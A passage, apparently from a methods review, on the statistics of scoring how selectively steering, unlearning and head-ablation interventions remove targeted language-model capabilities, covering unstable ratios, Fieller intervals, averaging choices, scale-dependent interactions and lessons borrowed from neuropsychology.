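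Those failures could have occurred even if the steering did no more damage than expected. A harmless intervention might change 3% of the answers at random, half of them for the better, on benchmarks of 1,500 questions each. The lower end of the interval would be about 0.9 points below the measured change, so a measured drop of only 0.2 points would fail a 1-point budget. The intervention would pass one benchmark about 61% of the time and, if the errors are independent, all three about 23% of the time. With a 3-point budget, it would almost always pass. Raj likewise warns that the low survival rate at 1 point may reflect the cautious intervals rather than real damage.

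A budget also limits collateral damage only on the benchmarks it includes. Under the 3-point budget, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, which was not among the three benchmarks included. However, the GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the drop was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

Raj also used equal collateral change to check that the steering directions themselves mattered. The controls were random directions, scaled until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real direction did. The random directions had almost no effect on the target behaviour, whereas the real ones had an average effect of 0.124. This is good evidence of selectivity, and it doesn't require deciding how to weigh T against C.

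Full curves are expensive when every point requires its own training run. Testing eight methods at five strengths, with three random seeds each, takes 120 unlearning runs, compared with 24 at a single strength. Yüce and colleagues paid $180 to grade one full evaluation, so at that rate grading alone would cost $21,600. Mixing parameters reduces the training runs to 24, because each unlearned model supplies a whole curve, but researchers still have to test every point they want to compare.

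## What happens to ratios when the denominator is near zero

A good removal method barely affects other skills, so its collateral effect, C, is close to zero. The ratio of target effect to collateral effect, T/C, is therefore least stable for the best methods.

As an example, the table gives six of the published sets of attention heads that Quirke knocked out, with effects in nats. C is the damage to the worst-hit control family.

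| Model and target | T | C | T − C | T / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 1.875 | 0.486 | 1.389 | 3.9 |
| Llama, digits | 0.545 | 0.014 | 0.531 | 39 |
| Llama, dates | 1.206 | 0.721 | 0.485 | 1.7 |
| Mistral, facts | 0.288 | −0.028 | 0.316 | −10 |
| Llama, facts | 0.271 | −0.007 | 0.278 | −39 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.166 | 0.005 | 0.161 | 33 |

Llama's facts set has the lowest ratio in the table because knocking it out harmed none of the controls. If its C had been 0.005 instead of −0.007, the ratio would have been 54 instead of −39, while the difference would have changed only from 0.278 to 0.266. Rounding also affects the ratio. The published C of 0.005 for Llama's arithmetic set could be anything from 0.0045 to 0.0055, which puts the ratio between 30 and 37.

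The ratios for single heads are worse. One head in Llama's digits set has a target damage of 0.137 and a selectivity of 0.137, so its C is zero to three decimal places and we cannot calculate a ratio. Another has a target damage of 0.103 and a selectivity of 0.104, so its C is about −0.001 and its ratio is about −103.

### Why the ratio has no average

Suppose an intervention has a true T of 0.20 and a true C of 0.03, so the true ratio is 6.7. We measure each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.02. The measured C will be negative in about 7% of evaluations. It will also be within 0.005 of zero about 7% of the time, which typically makes the ratio greater than 40 or less than −40.

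Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for researchers who divide one measurement by another, points out that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no mean or variance, because extreme values become rare too slowly. The chance that the measured C falls within a tiny distance of zero is proportional to that distance, so a ratio above 10,000 is about a tenth as likely as one above 1,000. Values ten times as large are a tenth as likely, so they add just as much to the average. This continues without end as the values grow, so the average never settles.

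If the true C is many standard errors from zero, we can ignore this. With a true C of 0.10 and the same error, we would measure a negative C about three times in ten million evaluations. If both true effects are zero, the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution. The average of many Cauchy values varies as much as a single value, so averaging the ratios from more evaluations would not make the result more precise.

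### When the usual error bar fails

The standard error that most researchers would calculate for a ratio comes from the delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight-line function of T and C near their measured values. For independent errors, it gives

SE(T/C) ≈ |T/C| × √(SE_T²/T² + SE_C²/C²)

The approximation is good if the error in C is small compared with C. Franz's simulations suggest using it only when the standard error of C is less than a third of C.

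Meeting that condition takes more questions as methods improve. In the earlier paired-test example, where C was 0.03, about 690 questions would be enough. If 3% of answers went from right to wrong instead of 5%, C would be 0.01 and the test would need about 4,500.

Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, tested the delta method on simulated data in which the denominator's individual values had a standard deviation of 1. When their true mean was 0.01, the method needed more than 300,000 observations for its 95% confidence intervals to contain the true ratio close to 95% of the time.

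### Fieller's interval

The statistician E. C. Fieller found an exact solution for normally distributed measurements. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, we can build it from a series of ordinary tests. If the true ratio is ρ, the true value of T − ρC is zero. We test this for every possible ρ and keep the values that the data do not reject. With independent errors, a 95% interval contains every ρ for which

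(T − ρC)² ≤ 1.96² × (SE_T² + ρ²SE_C²)

The test for ρ = 1 checks whether the difference score, T − C, is zero. It doesn't divide by C, so a value of C near zero causes no problem.

The inequality is quadratic in ρ, and the coefficient of ρ² is C² − 1.96²SE_C². If this coefficient is positive, the solutions lie between two limits. If it is negative, they can lie outside the limits, and the set of solutions has no upper or lower bound. The table compares the two methods for standard errors of 0.02.

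| | T = 0.20, C = 0.10 | T = 0.20, C = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ratio | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Delta method | 1.12 to 2.88 | −2.1 to 15.5 |
| Fieller | 1.34 to 3.38 | above 2.79 or below −21.6 |

In the first case, the coefficient is 0.0100 − 0.0015 = 0.0085, and Fieller's interval is finite but extends further above the estimate than below it. In the second, the coefficient is 0.0009 − 0.0015 = −0.0006. The data are compatible with a C of almost zero, so they can't rule out a ratio of 100 or −100.

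The delta interval in the second case is wrong at both ends. It includes zero, which would mean no effect on the target, although T is ten standard errors above zero. It also includes 1, although T − C is six standard errors above zero. At the upper end, it excludes every ratio above 15.5, which the data do not justify.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a way to draw the interval. Plot C on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis, so that each ratio is the slope of a line through the origin. Around the measured point, draw an ellipse that extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse have the slopes of Fieller's limits.

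In the first case, the ellipse is a circle of radius 0.039 centred 0.10 to the right of the vertical axis. In the second, the centre is 0.03 from the axis, so the circle crosses it. The lines from the origin through the circle include the vertical axis, whose slope is infinite, and steep lines on either side of it, with large positive slopes on one side and large negative slopes on the other.

They also use the drawing to prove that the method is exact. Look at the ellipse along the line whose slope is the true ratio. From that angle, the true point lines up with the origin, and the width of the ellipse is an ordinary 95% interval for the true point's position. The interval covers the true point exactly when the line crosses the ellipse, which happens 95% of the time. (With few observations, a slightly larger multiplier replaces 1.96.)

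If the ellipse contains the origin, every line through the origin crosses it, so the interval includes every possible ratio. A measured T of 0.03 and C of 0.02 would give this result, because neither effect is clearly different from zero.

### Why a finite interval is not always possible

Gleser and Hwang proved in 1987 that if a method always produces a bounded confidence interval for a ratio, its true confidence level can be arbitrarily far below the stated one. A reliable method must therefore sometimes produce an unbounded interval, which researchers understandably dislike.

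Suppose the true T is 0.20 and the true C shrinks from 0.001 to 0.0001 to 0.00001. With a standard error of 0.02, the measurements will be practically the same in all three cases, so the method will return much the same intervals. But the true ratio rises from 200 to 2,000 to 20,000. As C keeps shrinking, the true ratio will eventually lie outside nearly all of the intervals, however wide they usually are.

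The theorem also applies to the standard bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio on thousands of random resamples of the data. In simulations by Derumigny and colleagues, the bootstrap did better than the delta method, but its intervals are also always finite. Hwang's version of the bootstrap recalculates the test statistic behind Fieller's interval instead of the ratio, so it can produce an unbounded set.

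Different methods of calculating a ratio's confidence limits can give very different results on real data. Franz recalculated a ratio from a 2002 study by Pang, Gao and Wu, in which the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method gave one below 10.

Knowing that C cannot be smaller than some minimum helps, but only to a limited extent. Suppose that 7% of answers change on a control test of 1,000 questions and that C is certainly at least 0.03. The basic interval that Derumigny and colleagues construct is then finite and valid at confidence levels up to about 85%. If the minimum is 0.01, the interval has no guarantee at any level. Assuming a minimum is also odd in this field, because it rules out the perfectly selective method that researchers are looking for.

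### Fractional drops from a low starting score

Some scores that do not divide by C have a similar weakness. The forget quality used by Yüce and colleagues divides by the model's score before unlearning, so it becomes unstable when that score is low.

Suppose unlearning halves the score, and each score has an independent standard error of 0.02. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the 50% drop has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If it falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the standard error is about 22 points.

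Low starting scores are common when the target is a harmful tendency that the developer has already trained the model to suppress. *RepSelect* (2026) found that models readily displayed the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP, but largely suppressed harmful tendencies until extra training brought them out. Skipping that training before unlearning reduced the improvement by 14% to 66% on three other datasets, including ones for sycophancy and animal abuse. Bringing out the behaviour first would also raise the starting score, which is the denominator of a fractional drop.

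Subtracting the guessing rate makes the denominator even smaller. On a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, a model with 30% accuracy has a denominator of only five points, so a two-point error in its starting score changes the denominator by 40%. Dividing by a fixed number, such as the 0.75 in the product score that Atil and colleagues use, avoids this because a constant has no measurement error.

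When several methods start from the same model, an error in the starting score cannot change their order on forget quality, because all of them have the same denominator. It can change their order on unlearning quality. Without the rounding up to zero, that score equals

(retain score after ÷ before) − (forget score after ÷ before)

The two starting scores therefore determine how much forgetting counts relative to collateral damage. If the forget-set score starts at 0.2 and the retain-set score at 0.8, one point lost on the forget set counts four times as much as one point lost on the retain set. An error in the lower starting score has a large effect on this relative weight.

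### Recovery fractions

Recovery fractions come from activation patching, in which an experimenter copies activations from one run of a model into another. The experimenter first spoils the model's answer, for example by changing the prompt or knocking out a head, and then restores some of the original activations. The score is

recovery = (patched − spoiled) / (original − spoiled)

A value of 1 means that the patch repaired all the damage. The denominator is the damage, so when the damage is small, a tiny change looks like a large recovery. The normalised score for removing spurious correlations in *SAEBench* has the same form.

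Quirke reports a recovery of 1.189 for one head, which means that restoring its activations gained back 19% more than the original damage. That damage was only 0.103 nats, so the excess is about 0.02 nats, measured on a family of 25 questions. The same excess on Qwen's times set, where the damage was 1.875 nats, would have given a recovery of 1.01.

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) encountered this problem with a model whose scores were all close together. The paper therefore moved percentage recovery to an appendix and instead counted how often the patched model still ranked the right text above the wrong one. This measure, rank recovery, always lies between 0 and 1, but it does not measure how far the right text scored above the wrong one.

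Checking for division by zero offers little protection. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read bar charts, reports that no denominator was smaller than 0.000001. A denominator of 0.001 would pass that check and turn a change of 0.05 into a recovery of 50. The denominators in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) are much more reassuring, averaging 10 to 13 logits (the raw scores from which a model calculates probabilities), although individual denominators could still be small.

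### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

Researchers with many prompts can calculate a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios, or average the numerators and denominators separately, then divide. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose the original model prefers the right answer by 4.0 logits on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a part of the model on its own prefers it by 3.6 and 0.5. The ratios are 90% and 500%, which average 295%. Dividing the averages gives 100%.

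*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the order of averaging and dividing changed the result of a well-known study of GPT-2. The study identified a circuit, a set of components thought to choose the right name to complete a sentence about two people, such as one in which John buys flowers for Mary. It divided the circuit's average preference for the right name by the full model's, and reported that the circuit preserved 87% of that preference. Averaging the percentages from individual prompts instead gave a substantially higher figure, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

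Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives more weight to prompts with large denominators. This is usually sensible because the model clearly shows the behaviour on those prompts, but it can hide variation between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but did poorly on many individual prompts, so they recommend looking at the worst cases as well.

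Averaging the ratios is riskier because a single ratio with a small denominator can dominate the average. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) averages recovery over 500 pairs of prompt templates, patching in both directions between two models. The two ratios for each pair have denominators of the same size, so if the models barely differ on a pair, both of its ratios can distort the average.

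In Franz's simulations, averaged ratios were biased, and the bias remained as the sample grew. Confidence intervals from 500 observations were narrower than those from 20 but still centred on the wrong value, so they missed the true ratio more often. Discarding the most extreme ratios reduced the variability but not the bias.

The choice between averaging ratios and dividing averages also arises with random seeds. For the five maths heads that Bair and colleagues knocked out, T averaged 40.6 points and C averaged 1.0. C values of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 on the three seeds would fit the published spread. If T was 40.6 on every seed, the three T/C ratios would average 89, but dividing the averages gives 41.

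### Repairs and what they measure

Researchers can stabilize a ratio in several ways, but most of them change what it measures. The table shows four of these methods applied to the sets of heads from the start of this section.

| Model and target | T / (C + 0.01) | T / (C + 0.05) | (T − C) / (T + C) | C / T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Llama, digits | 23 | 8.5 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
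| Llama, dates | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, facts | −16 | 13 | 1.22 | −0.10 |
| Llama, facts | 90 | 6.3 | 1.05 | −0.03 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 11 | 3.0 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Adding a constant of 0.01 to the denominator puts Llama's facts set first and leaves Mistral's with a negative score, while a constant of 0.05 puts Mistral's first. The constant has the same effect as adding that much collateral damage to every set, so as it grows, the ranking approaches a ranking by T alone. A researcher who uses one should choose it before seeing the results and explain why damage below that level doesn't matter.

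Excluding every set whose denominator, C, is within 0.05 of zero would remove six of the 16 sets for which Quirke gives figures. Quirke judged all six to be cleanly selective, so the rule would discard many of the best results.

Reporting a ratio only when Fieller's interval is finite would also bias the reported results. Suppose the true target effect T is 0.20 and the true collateral effect C is 0.01, each measured with a standard error of 0.02. The interval is finite in about 8% of evaluations, mostly when the measured C is much too high, and only about 60% of the reported 95% intervals contain the true ratio. If the true C is 0.001, about 6% of them do.

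Exclusion is easier to defend in activation patching. In one test, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) removed prompt pairs with small denominators and kept 229 of 256. A model's logits on a given prompt are essentially fixed, so this filter does not select on measurement noise, as a filter on C does. The score becomes the average recovery on prompts where there was something to recover.

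Taking the logarithm of T/C turns the ratio into a difference, log T − log C. *Basis-Adaptive Sparse-State Simulation of Quantum Circuits* (2026) averages ratios on this scale because they span several orders of magnitude. For the three hypothetical seeds, averaging this way would give a typical ratio of 57, between the 41 and 89 above.

For T = 0.20 and C = 0.10, a 95% interval calculated on the log scale runs from 1.29 to 3.10, which is closer to Fieller's interval than the delta interval is. But logarithms require both effects to be positive, so this method cannot be used for either facts set in the table. The log scale also treats cutting collateral damage from 1 point to half a point as equal to cutting it from 20 points to 10, though few developers would value them equally.

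One alternative to T/C is the score (T − C)/(T + C), which lies between −1 and 1 when T and C are both positive. In that case it ranks interventions in the same order as T/C, so it doesn't make the ranking more reliable, but it does stop a few huge values from dominating an average. When C is negative, the score goes above 1, which puts those interventions at the correct end of the scale. The score is unstable when T + C is near zero, which mostly affects interventions that had little effect.

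The inverted ratio, C/T, is the collateral damage per unit of target effect, so lower is better. It contains the same information as T/C but divides by the effect that a successful removal makes large. It also doesn't jump when C is slightly negative, so the two facts sets rank first, as they should. When T = 0.20 and C = 0.03, C/T is 0.15 and Fieller's interval is −0.05 to 0.36. These limits are the reciprocals of −21.6 and 2.79, the limits for T/C, so the unbounded set for T/C becomes an ordinary interval. C/T is unstable when T is near zero, but then the removal has failed and its selectivity hardly matters.

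With the same measurements, the difference T − C is 0.17, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.23. Its mean and variance exist, and it needs no special treatment when C is zero. But it measures how many more points the target lost than the control, which is different from what the ratio measures.

If doubling the strength of an intervention doubles both effects, their difference also doubles, while T/C and C/T stay the same. Llama's dates and digits sets have similar differences, 0.485 and 0.531, but knocking out the dates set did 0.721 nats of damage to another family, compared with 0.014 for the digits set. A researcher who wants to know how much damage comes with each unit of removal therefore has good reason to use a ratio. C/T with Fieller's interval is the safest of these forms.

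## Whether subtraction removes the effect of general damage

Subtracting C from T removes the effect of general damage only if that damage lowers both test scores by the same amount. Otherwise, the score is not valid, because it measures something other than selectivity. It can still be reliable, because the same error can recur across new seeds and new sets of questions.

Suppose an intervention lowers a model's log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on every question. (If p is the probability of a correct answer, the log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)].) Accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.36 on the target test and from 0.90 to 0.77 on the control test. T is 0.24 and C is 0.13, so T − C is 0.11, although the intervention isn't selective. With 10,000 questions per test, this score would be about 13 standard errors above zero.

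The table shows how much accuracy the same damage removes from other starting accuracies. The values for the four-choice test are based on the assumptions that the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer and that the damage lowers the log-odds of knowing it.

| Accuracy before | Drop, open-ended test | Drop, four-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
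| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Mild damage barely lowers accuracy near the ceiling, because the model gets most answers right by a wide margin, and accuracy can't fall much further once it is close to the guessing rate.

The model that Koh and colleagues started from scored 53.0% on WMDP's biology questions and 45.0% on MMLU. The same uniform damage would lower these scores by about 15 and 11 points, giving a T − C of about 4 points. Destroying all of the model's knowledge would lower both scores to 25%, giving a T − C of 8 points.

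The error can also change sign as the damage gets worse. In the first example, lowering the log-odds by 2 gives a T − C of 0.08, but lowering them by 3 gives −0.06, because the control score could drop further.

### Discriminating power

Psychologists encountered this problem in research on schizophrenia. Patients do worse than healthy people on almost every task, so researchers who want to find a specific impairment look for tasks on which patients do especially badly. In *Problems in the measurement of cognitive deficit* (1973), Chapman and Chapman argued that artefacts made most of the several dozen such studies published each year hard to interpret. Some tasks show a general impairment more clearly than others.

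Suppose two tests both measure one general ability, plus some error. If people's true scores on a test have a standard deviation of s points, a group whose ability is one standard deviation below average will score s points lower. The Chapmans called a test's capacity to reveal such differences its discriminating power, and proposed measuring it by the true-score variance, s²:

discriminating power = variance of the scores × reliability

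If one test has a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.9, and another has a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.6, their discriminating powers are 90 and 15. The group would score √90, or 9.5 points, lower on the first test and √15, or 3.9 points, lower on the second. Dividing each deficit by the test's standard deviation gives 0.95 and 0.77, so standardising the scores reduces the artefact but doesn't remove it.

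Questions of medium difficulty tend to make a test better at separating people. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 0.60 and 0.09 when p is 0.90. The slope of accuracy against log-odds is also p(1 − p), so slight damage changes accuracy most on the questions that best separate people.

In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), Chapman and Chapman recall that contradictory findings in their field, some of them their own, led them to the problem. They add that it matters equally for studies of children, studies of patients with brain damage, and many studies in which accuracy varies between conditions. The last group includes studies that test a model before and after an intervention.

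Vytal, Cornwell and colleagues (2013), in *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition*, used discriminating power to check their results. They gave 24 healthy adults memory tasks in which participants compared each letter or location with the one shown one, two or three steps earlier. During some blocks, the participants knew they might receive an electric shock. The threat made them less accurate on the two easier letter tasks but not on the hardest one, and it impaired their performance on the location tasks at every level.

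The tasks might have differed only in sensitivity, so Vytal and colleagues multiplied the variance of accuracy in the safe blocks by its reliability:

| Task | Discriminating power | Did the threat impair accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, easy | 12.72 | yes |
| Letters, hardest | 33.36 | no |
| Locations, hardest | 49.25 | yes |

The comparison between the two letter tasks is convincing because the less sensitive task showed the impairment, and an artefact would have produced the opposite pattern. The comparison between the two hardest tasks is weaker. Their discriminating powers did not differ significantly, but with only 24 people that is not good evidence that they were equal. If the measured values are accurate, a general impairment would look about a fifth larger on the location task than on the letter task. That difference is too small to explain the result, because accuracy on the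 hardest letter task was, if anything, slightly better under threat.

The t-tests that Vytal and colleagues report seem to require a separate value for each person, whereas the Chapmans' measure describes the spread between people, so the quantity tested may not be quite the same as the Chapmans' measure.

### Matching the tests

The Chapmans' remedy was to match the two tests before using them. A researcher gives a large pool of questions to healthy people and selects two sets with the same reliability, distribution of scores and distribution of question difficulty. The matching excludes patients because, if it included them, the researcher might choose easier questions for the skill they had lost and so hide the loss.

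For capability removal, the equivalent is to match the target and control questions on unmodified models. Matching only the average accuracy is not enough. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on one test. On another, it has a 99% chance on half the questions and a 21% chance on the rest, which also averages 60%. If the log-odds of a correct answer fall by 1 on every question, accuracy drops by 24 points on the first test and 7 on the second.

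General damage can affect the target and control scores differently even when the original model scores the same on both. In SAEBench's unlearning test, the original model scores 100% on both the target and the control, but it may give the right answer only slightly more probability than the alternatives on some questions and much more on others. If the target test has more questions with a small gap, mild general damage will look like selective forgetting.

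There are several objections to matching:

- It may be impossible without distorting the tests. To match a hard biology test with a general one, a researcher might have to discard most of the easy general questions, and the remaining control would no longer represent what users need the model to do.
- Discriminating power may be a poor guide to how tests respond to damage. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power*, a simulation study, questions the Chapmans' measure. One reason for doubt is that the variance among healthy people describes a test's sensitivity at their level of ability, while severely impaired patients are on a different part of the curve.
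- Reliability and variance have no obvious value for a single model. They depend on which other models are in the comparison group, as the earlier discussion of leaderboards showed.

Vision researchers have found ways to avoid matching. *Windows to the soul* (Yoon, Sheremata and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments that vary the difficulty of one task and plot accuracy against difficulty. Patients who make mistakes even when the stimulus is obvious are probably losing attention, so accuracy on the easiest stimuli helps to separate lapses from a real loss of sensitivity. An AI researcher could similarly test arithmetic on numbers of increasing length. If a model starts failing one in five single-digit sums after the removal, it has probably lost something more basic than arithmetic, such as the ability to follow the answer format.

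Another approach is to compare two versions of the same task. A striped background makes a striped patch look fainter, especially when the stripes are parallel. Yoon and colleagues found that patients needed more contrast than healthy people overall, but the direction of the background stripes affected them less. The two versions make the same demands on attention and memory, so a general impairment is unlikely to explain this smaller effect. In some related experiments, patients judged contrast more accurately than healthy people did, which is even harder to attribute to a general impairment.

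### Interactions that depend on the scale

T − C is a statistical interaction, because it measures whether the effect of one variable (before or after the removal) depends on another (target or control test). Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that many interactions have no clear meaning when scores are percentages of correct answers.

Loftus gives the example of a memory experiment in which recall falls faster in one condition than in another. This may not mean that people forget faster in that condition, because recall is only a stand-in for the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows exactly how quality translates into correct answers. Loftus draws four possible curves for this relationship, and in all of them recall rises with quality. With two of the curves, quality also falls faster in the condition where recall fell faster. With the third, it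 falls equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth, it falls more slowly in that condition.

The same reversal can occur in a removal experiment. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.45 on the target and from 0.95 to 0.87 on the control. The target loses 15 percentage points and the control loses 8. But in log-odds the target loses 0.61 and the control loses 1.04, so on that scale the intervention seems to have damaged the control more.

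If the only distortion is a curve that flattens towards the top, Loftus's rules imply that a target that starts above the control and still loses more points really did lose more. For example, a ceiling cannot explain why a target fell from 0.90 to 0.70 while a control fell from 0.60 to 0.50. If the curve also flattens at the bottom, as it does near a guessing rate, only a crossover is safe from distortion. In a crossover, the order of the results for one variable depends on the other, as when the target starts above the control and ends below it. No rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove a crossover.

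Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the argument to all three effects in a two-by-two experiment (the overall effect of each variable and their interaction) and argue that the smallest is always uninterpretable. In a removal experiment where both scores fall, the interaction is larger than at least one of the other two effects only if the target score starts above the control score and ends below it, which is the same crossover condition.

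This condition has a weakness when the target and the control are separate benchmarks. Loftus assumes that the same curve relates quality to accuracy for all four results. WMDP and MMLU each have their own curve, so replacing some MMLU questions with easier ones could create or remove a crossover even if the model stayed the same.

### Chance correction and log-odds

Loftus notes that researchers who know the curve can avoid the problem by converting the scores before subtracting. Two conversions are common for AI benchmarks.

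The first is chance correction, which Atil and colleagues apply to four-choice tests by rescaling accuracy to (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. This helps when the two tests have different guessing rates. If a model's chance of knowing the answer falls from 0.60 to 0.36 on both tests, accuracy falls by 24 points when the questions are open-ended but by only 18 when they have four choices. Chance correction makes both drops 24 points.

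When both tests have four choices, chance correction multiplies T − C by 4/3, so it enlarges any artefact by the same factor. It also assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses at random. A model that can rule out one wrong option will score above 25%, and one that refuses to answer will score lower.

The second conversion is to log-odds, which gives the correct answer of zero in the opening example because that example assumes general damage lowers log-odds equally on both tests. But general damage may not lower log-odds equally. It might instead destroy a fixed share of the model's knowledge, or remove the same number of points from each test. The table shows the selectivity calculated on each scale for these three kinds of general damage, where the correct answer is always zero, on tests that start at 0.60 and 0.90.

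| General damage | Accuracy | Fraction of starting accuracy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds fall by 1 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Model loses 20% of its correct answers | −0.06 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Accuracy falls by 10 points | 0 | 0.06 | −0.41 |

Each scale is right for only one of the three kinds of damage. A researcher can reduce the uncertainty by checking whether a conclusion holds on all three scales, but the conclusion could still be wrong, since real damage may follow a fourth pattern.

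Log-odds are also noisy at the extremes. On a four-choice test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the chance-corrected log-odds is about 0.08 at an accuracy of 0.60. It rises to about 0.7 at an accuracy of 0.27, where a successful removal might leave the model. The log-odds are undefined at accuracies of 0.25 or below.

Quirke's scores use yet another scale, the log-probability of the correct answer. Lowering the log-odds of the correct answer by 1 reduces its log-probability by 0.16 nats on a prompt where the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and by 0.93 nats where the model gave it 0.1. Damage that lowered the log-odds equally on every prompt would therefore seem to target whichever family of questions had the lowest probabilities for the correct answer.

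An unexpected result in SAEBench may have a similar cause. Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-1B, a small open model, and on a copy of it with random parameters. They compared the two using targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which contrasts the accuracy loss of classifiers for a targeted concept with that of classifiers for other concepts. The features from the random model scored higher, although that model had no learned knowledge to separate.

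They attribute this to the classifiers' lower starting accuracy on the random model, and warn that comparing TPP between models may be misleading. In a related test, classifiers that read the models' activations directly were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. If removing some features lowered the log-odds by 1 in both cases, accuracy would fall by 9 points on the trained model and 18 on the random one, so the random model could get twice the score for the same effect.

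This explanation is plausible, but Karvonen and colleagues do not report testing it, for example by recalculating TPP on another scale. The random model's features might also separate the concepts better simply by detecting particular words. A random network still passes on some information about which words are in the text, and a feature that detects the word "dentist" could isolate that profession quite well. The trained model's features did better on most of the other measures in the comparison, including one for removing unwanted correlations.

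### Double dissociations

Neuropsychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence that two abilities are separate. *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition* (Gerlach and Starrfelt, 2024) defines a strong dissociation as impairment in both abilities, with one much worse than the other. In a classical dissociation, one ability is impaired and the other is normal.

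A strong dissociation can easily be an artefact. Gerlach and Starrfelt had earlier studied ten people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces, who also had some difficulty recognising objects. Faces resemble one another more than most objects do, so the face tests may have been harder. By varying how similar the pictures were, the researchers could make the group look worse at faces, worse at houses or equally bad at both.

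By contrast, a new group of 21 people had clear problems with faces but performed normally on demanding tests of object recognition. The similarity of the pictures could not explain this difference. An apparently selective deficit can therefore be an artefact in one group and real in another with the same diagnosis.

In a double dissociation, one intervention damages skill X more than a second does, and the second damages skill Y more than the first does. Each comparison uses scores from a single test, so the two tests can have different scales. This pattern also rules out general damage as the only cause. If the interventions differed only in how much general damage they did, the more destructive one would lower both scores at least as much as the other.

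In *Post-stroke lesion correlates of errors in verbal and spatial production tasks*, Visalli, Maldonado and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of this kind in 110 stroke patients. Damage to the white matter of the left frontal lobe was associated with errors on a drawing task, and damage on the right with errors on a word task. If the tasks differed only in sensitivity, damage on either side should have affected the more sensitive task more. Damage to another region in the right frontal lobe was associated with errors on both tasks, a pattern closer to general damage.

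Quirke's results also contain a double dissociation. In Llama, knocking out the heads for digits hurt performance on digits and barely affected facts, while knocking out the heads for facts hurt performance on facts and slightly improved it on digits. Rescaling the scores for digits or facts could not reverse these comparisons, although measurement error could.

The results are closer for the date and time heads in the same model. The times set did 0.763 nats of damage to times, and the dates set may have done as much as 0.721. Both sets could therefore be doing a good deal of shared damage and still produce a double dissociation, which shows that two interventions have different effects but not that either is very selective.

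### Control interventions

Instead of rescaling the tests, a researcher can measure how their scores change under an intervention with no intended target, such as knocking out the same number of randomly chosen heads or steering in a random direction of the same length. If the random intervention lowers the target score by more than the control score, the difference estimates the artefact.

However, directions of equal size can do unequal damage. A model may react strongly to a direction it uses but hardly react to a random one of the same length. Raj dealt with this problem by matching the controls on off-target change, but a random direction still lacks whatever the real intervention shares with related ones. For example, instructions to reason like a philosopher might change a model's answers in the same general way whichever philosopher they name.

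Xu and Sun (2026) used a rival intervention as the control in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built steering vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They made each vector by contrasting an instruction to use that framework with a neutral instruction. Another AI model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on how well it applied each framework.

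Their measure, specificity, compares the two vectors on the same score:

- Kantian specificity = Kantian score with the Kantian vector − Kantian score with the utilitarian vector
- utilitarian specificity = utilitarian score with the utilitarian vector − utilitarian score with the Kantian vector

They report the average of the two. To see why generic effects largely cancel, suppose neither vector has an effect specific to its framework. The Kantian vector has a generic strength of 1 and the utilitarian vector 0.8. A generic push of strength 1 raises the Kantian score by 0.05 and the utilitarian score by 0.15.

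| Vector | Change in Kantian score | Change in utilitarian score | Target minus rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Utilitarian | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Subtracting one score from the other makes the utilitarian vector look selective and the Kantian one look counterproductive. The two specificities are 0.01 and −0.03, so their average is −0.01. In general, the remaining error is half the difference between the vectors' generic strengths multiplied by the difference between the scores' sensitivities, so it is zero if either the strengths or the sensitivities are equal. The average specificity equals the average of the last column, so the method still uses T − C but cancels most of its bias by swapping target and control.

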